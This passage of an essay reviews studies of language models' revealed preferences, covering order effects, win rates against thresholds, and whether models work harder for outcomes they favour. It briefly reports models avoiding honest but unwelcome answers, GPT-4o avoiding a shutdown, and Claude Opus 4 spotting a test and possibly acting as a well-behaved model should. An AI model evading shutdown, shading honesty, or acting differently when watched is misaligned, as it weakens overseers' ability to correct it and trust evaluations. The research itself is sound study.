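In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues gave models pairs of questions and had them choose one to answer. They took 180 questions from the website Quora and divided them into nine types, such as explaining a concept or advising on a relationship. They wrote 20 more, which they called "leisure" questions, by letting models write whatever they liked and working backwards to questions that might have prompted it. Each model made 900 choices.

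For nearly every model, the leisure questions ranked first, followed by explaining concepts and solving technical problems. Ethical judgements and product recommendations ranked low for all 20 models. Models also tended to avoid questions when an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking.

A third experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic work assignments from different occupations. Models favoured professional, scientific and technical work and tended to avoid real estate. To save money, the researchers cut off the answers after 300 tokens. The models weren't told about this limit, so they chose as if they would have to do the whole job.

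The researchers turned these choices into scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which sports statisticians also use to rank players. Each task gets a score s, and the odds that a model chooses X over Y depend on the difference between their scores. Wang and colleagues added a number f for any general tendency to choose the first option:

ln(odds of choosing X) = s(X) − s(Y) + f if X comes first,

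ln(odds of choosing X) = s(X) − s(Y) − f if X comes second.

Suppose a model chooses X 90 per cent of the time when X comes first and 40 per cent of the time when it comes second. The log odds are 2.20 and −0.41. Half their sum, 0.90, is the difference between the scores, and half their difference, 1.30, is f, the effect of order. Order therefore influences this choice more than the tasks do. Without it, the model would choose X about 71 per cent of the time.

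Some real models had much larger order effects. When choosing between two jobs it otherwise liked equally, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the one listed first by odds of 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the one listed second by about 40 to 1. The effect was smaller on average in models that reason before answering. The formula can remove an order effect from the scores, but when the effect is this large, the model's choices contain very little information about which job it prefers.

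Anthropic also publishes evidence about the preferences of its Claude models in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Wang and colleagues say that the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos report revealed preferences about five features of a task: how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent it is, and how much agency it involves. A preference for a feature does not establish a threshold, because finding one requires increasing some drawback until the model gives up the task.

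### Why a high win rate isn't a threshold

Wang and colleagues measure the *strength* of a model's preferences by how far its choices are from 50-50, on average, after removing the effect of presentation order. If the model would choose one task over another 95 per cent of the time, that pair contributes 0.45. But a person who always chooses tea over coffee may only slightly prefer tea. A win rate mainly shows how consistently an agent chooses one option, while a threshold shows how much it would put up with to get that option.

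We can see the difference by adding noise to our model of choice. Let Δu be the extra utility of the preferred task, c the amount of a burden attached to it, and τ the amount of noise in the agent's decisions. The chance of choosing the preferred task is

1 / (1 + e^(−(Δu − k × c)/τ)).

With no burden, the win rate depends on Δu/τ, so a stronger preference or less noise will raise it. The agent chooses each task half the time when k × c equals Δu, so the threshold is c = Δu/k, which doesn't depend on noise. Noise also cancels in the formula that Keeling and colleagues used, because β₀ is Δu/τ and β₁ is −k/τ.

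Suppose each temperature conversion is a burden of 0.1 to three models, which can choose a preferred task only if they also do some conversions:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra utility of the preferred task | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Noise | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Win rate with no conversions | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Threshold | 10 conversions | 10 conversions | 40 conversions |

B and C have the same win rate, but C would do four times as many conversions to get what it prefers. B's high win rate comes from its consistency.

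A language model's *temperature* works like τ. The model gives every possible next token a score and picks one partly at random, and the temperature controls how random the pick is. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove that when a model answers with a single token, its choices follow exactly the kind of noisy choice rule that economists have long used to describe people, with the scores as utilities and the temperature as the amount of noise. At a temperature close to zero, the model chooses the highest-scoring option every time, so a 100 per cent win rate shows which option it prefers, but not by how much.

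In Wang and colleagues' experiment on questions, more capable models had stronger preferences by their measure, with a correlation of 0.51, and made choices that formed fewer inconsistent cycles. All 20 models ran at the same temperature, but some may still have chosen more noisily than others, because their scores were closer together or because they reasoned less before choosing. More capable models may also be better at telling the questions apart. So they may choose their favourite tasks more reliably than weaker models do without wanting them more.

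A threshold may shift with small changes in presentation that would leave a high win rate unchanged. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. All of them were averse to risk, to different degrees, and they ranked the investments fairly consistently. But moving an option to another place on the list, or adding a third one that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original options to the other. This rarely changed the model's choice unless it was nearly indifferent between the two, as it is near a threshold.

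### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

If a model wants an outcome, we might expect it to work harder to bring it about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models. They first worked out how each model ranked outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. The rankings were very consistent and correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices set aside to test them.

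Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other models compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

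The panel preferred the entry with the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 48.7 to 53.6), no better than chance. A bigger gap between the outcomes made no difference. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Change to the prompt | How often the panel preferred the changed version |
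|---|---|
| Stressing how important it was to do well | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Making the prize a harmful outcome instead of naming none | 40.5% |

The models could do better work, and the panel could recognise it. Some of the improvement was simply greater length. Urging models to do well made their essays about 17 words longer and their incident reports about 66 words longer, and the panel tended to favour longer entries. Offering the models a preferred outcome changed average essay length by less than a word.

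Perhaps the models didn't try harder because they didn't believe in the sponsor. The harmful prizes are some evidence against this, because the models responded to them even though they were just as fictional. But a model trained to avoid harmful requests may write worse when it gets one, whether or not it expects harm to follow.

Katarina Slama and colleagues found something similar in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

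These results don't contradict Wang and colleagues, because the two groups tested preferences for different things. A model that picks a question about memory gets to write about memory immediately, whereas writing a good essay so that a sponsor will save lives requires a preference about something that happens after the essay is finished. A model could have stable preferences about what to write next without having any about what happens later.

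### Spending someone else's money

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, gave models 240 choices between hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features, and told each model to decide for a user. They used the choices to estimate the largest extra price a model would accept for each feature. If a harbour view raises the utility of a room by 1.5 and each extra Hong Kong dollar lowers it by 0.005, the model would pay up to 300 dollars extra for the view.

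The larger models gave usable results, and their estimated willingness to pay was generally higher than that of the human guests in an earlier study. The researchers dropped several smaller models, partly because they kept choosing the first room or seemed to prefer higher prices. The estimates rose when the prompt said the user was on a business trip paid for by an employer, and fell when it said the user was a student on a tight budget.

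That is what a good travel agent should do, so these amounts don't measure the model's own desires. The user pays for the room and sleeps in it. The model is predicting how much a view is worth to the user, and it can do that carefully without wanting the view itself.

Models are only partly consistent outside the hotel, too. Yamin and colleagues (2026) compared models' revealed preferences with their stated ones and, according to Wang and colleagues, found only moderate coherence.

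### Other explanations for the choices

Developers train models to please users, so a model in the points game might treat the mention of pain as a hint to play carefully. Wang and colleagues argue that pleasing people can't explain tedium aversion, because users would want a model to do their tedious work. But their prompt told models to pick either list, and nobody in it needed the longer one, so a model that chose 20 conversions over 40 wasn't letting anyone down.

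A model may also be role-playing. Language models learn from human writing, in which people avoid pain and fictional robots resist being switched off, and a model may continue the story as such a character would. The threshold can still predict the model's behavior as long as the model plays the same character everywhere. If the model behaves differently when a prompt gives it a different character, the threshold applies only to the character that was tested.

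Wording clearly explains some of the results. GPT-4o avoided a shutdown of zero length, and Llama 3.3 70B chose almost any job that came first.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is in an experiment and act as it thinks a well-behaved model should. In pilot runs, Claude Opus 4 often suggested that the four rooms were a test, but it stopped after Tagliabue and Dung changed the letters. Wang and colleagues think this is less of a problem for their experiment, because it isn't obvious which of two ordinary questions a model should choose. That seems fair for most of their pairs, but a model might well avoid an obscene question because it suspects a test.

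### A test with a growing chore

We could combine the best parts of these experiments by using a tedious chore as the obstacle and making the model do it:

1. Find a chore that the model avoids but almost never gets wrong, such as copying a list of numbers. Check that it takes the shorter list when nothing else differs, in either order and with several wordings.
2. Choose two goals, such as answering a question about memory and explaining how a lock works, and one dull alternative, such as listing capital cities. All three should need answers of about the same length.
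3. Let the model try the chore and the tasks, so that it knows what each involves and learns that the experimenter keeps to the deal.
4. Offer one goal with a list to copy first, or the dull alternative with no list. Start with no numbers to copy, then try 10, 20, 40 and so on, in random order and in separate conversations. A program should check the copying before the model can go on.
5. Find the length of list at which the model chooses the goal half the time, and do the same for the other goal.

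If a model would copy up to 80 numbers to write about memory but only up to 20 to explain the lock, it wants to write about memory more. How much more would be uncertain, because the 80th number may be more of a burden than the first. A second obstacle, such as giving up part of a fixed allowance of words for free writing, would show whether the model still ranks the two tasks in the same order. We would also avoid threatening a model with deletion or promising it leisure that nobody intends to provide. Mikaelson and colleagues say some researchers on AI welfare advise against doing so.

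To see whether the model is trying to please the user, we could tell it in some runs that the user wants the question about memory answered, and in others that the user prefers the capital cities. If the threshold rises and falls with the user's wishes, it mostly measures obedience. To test for role-play, we could give the model several characters and see whether the threshold stays the same. We could also place the same choice inside a long, ordinary job, where the model has to decide what to do next and nothing suggests that anyone is studying its preferences.

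A threshold that survived all this might still come from training. Buchanan and Foster retrained one model to have particular levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. A developer could presumably do the same with a preference for questions about memory. If we had copies of a model from before and after each stage of training, we could test them all to find out when the threshold appeared.
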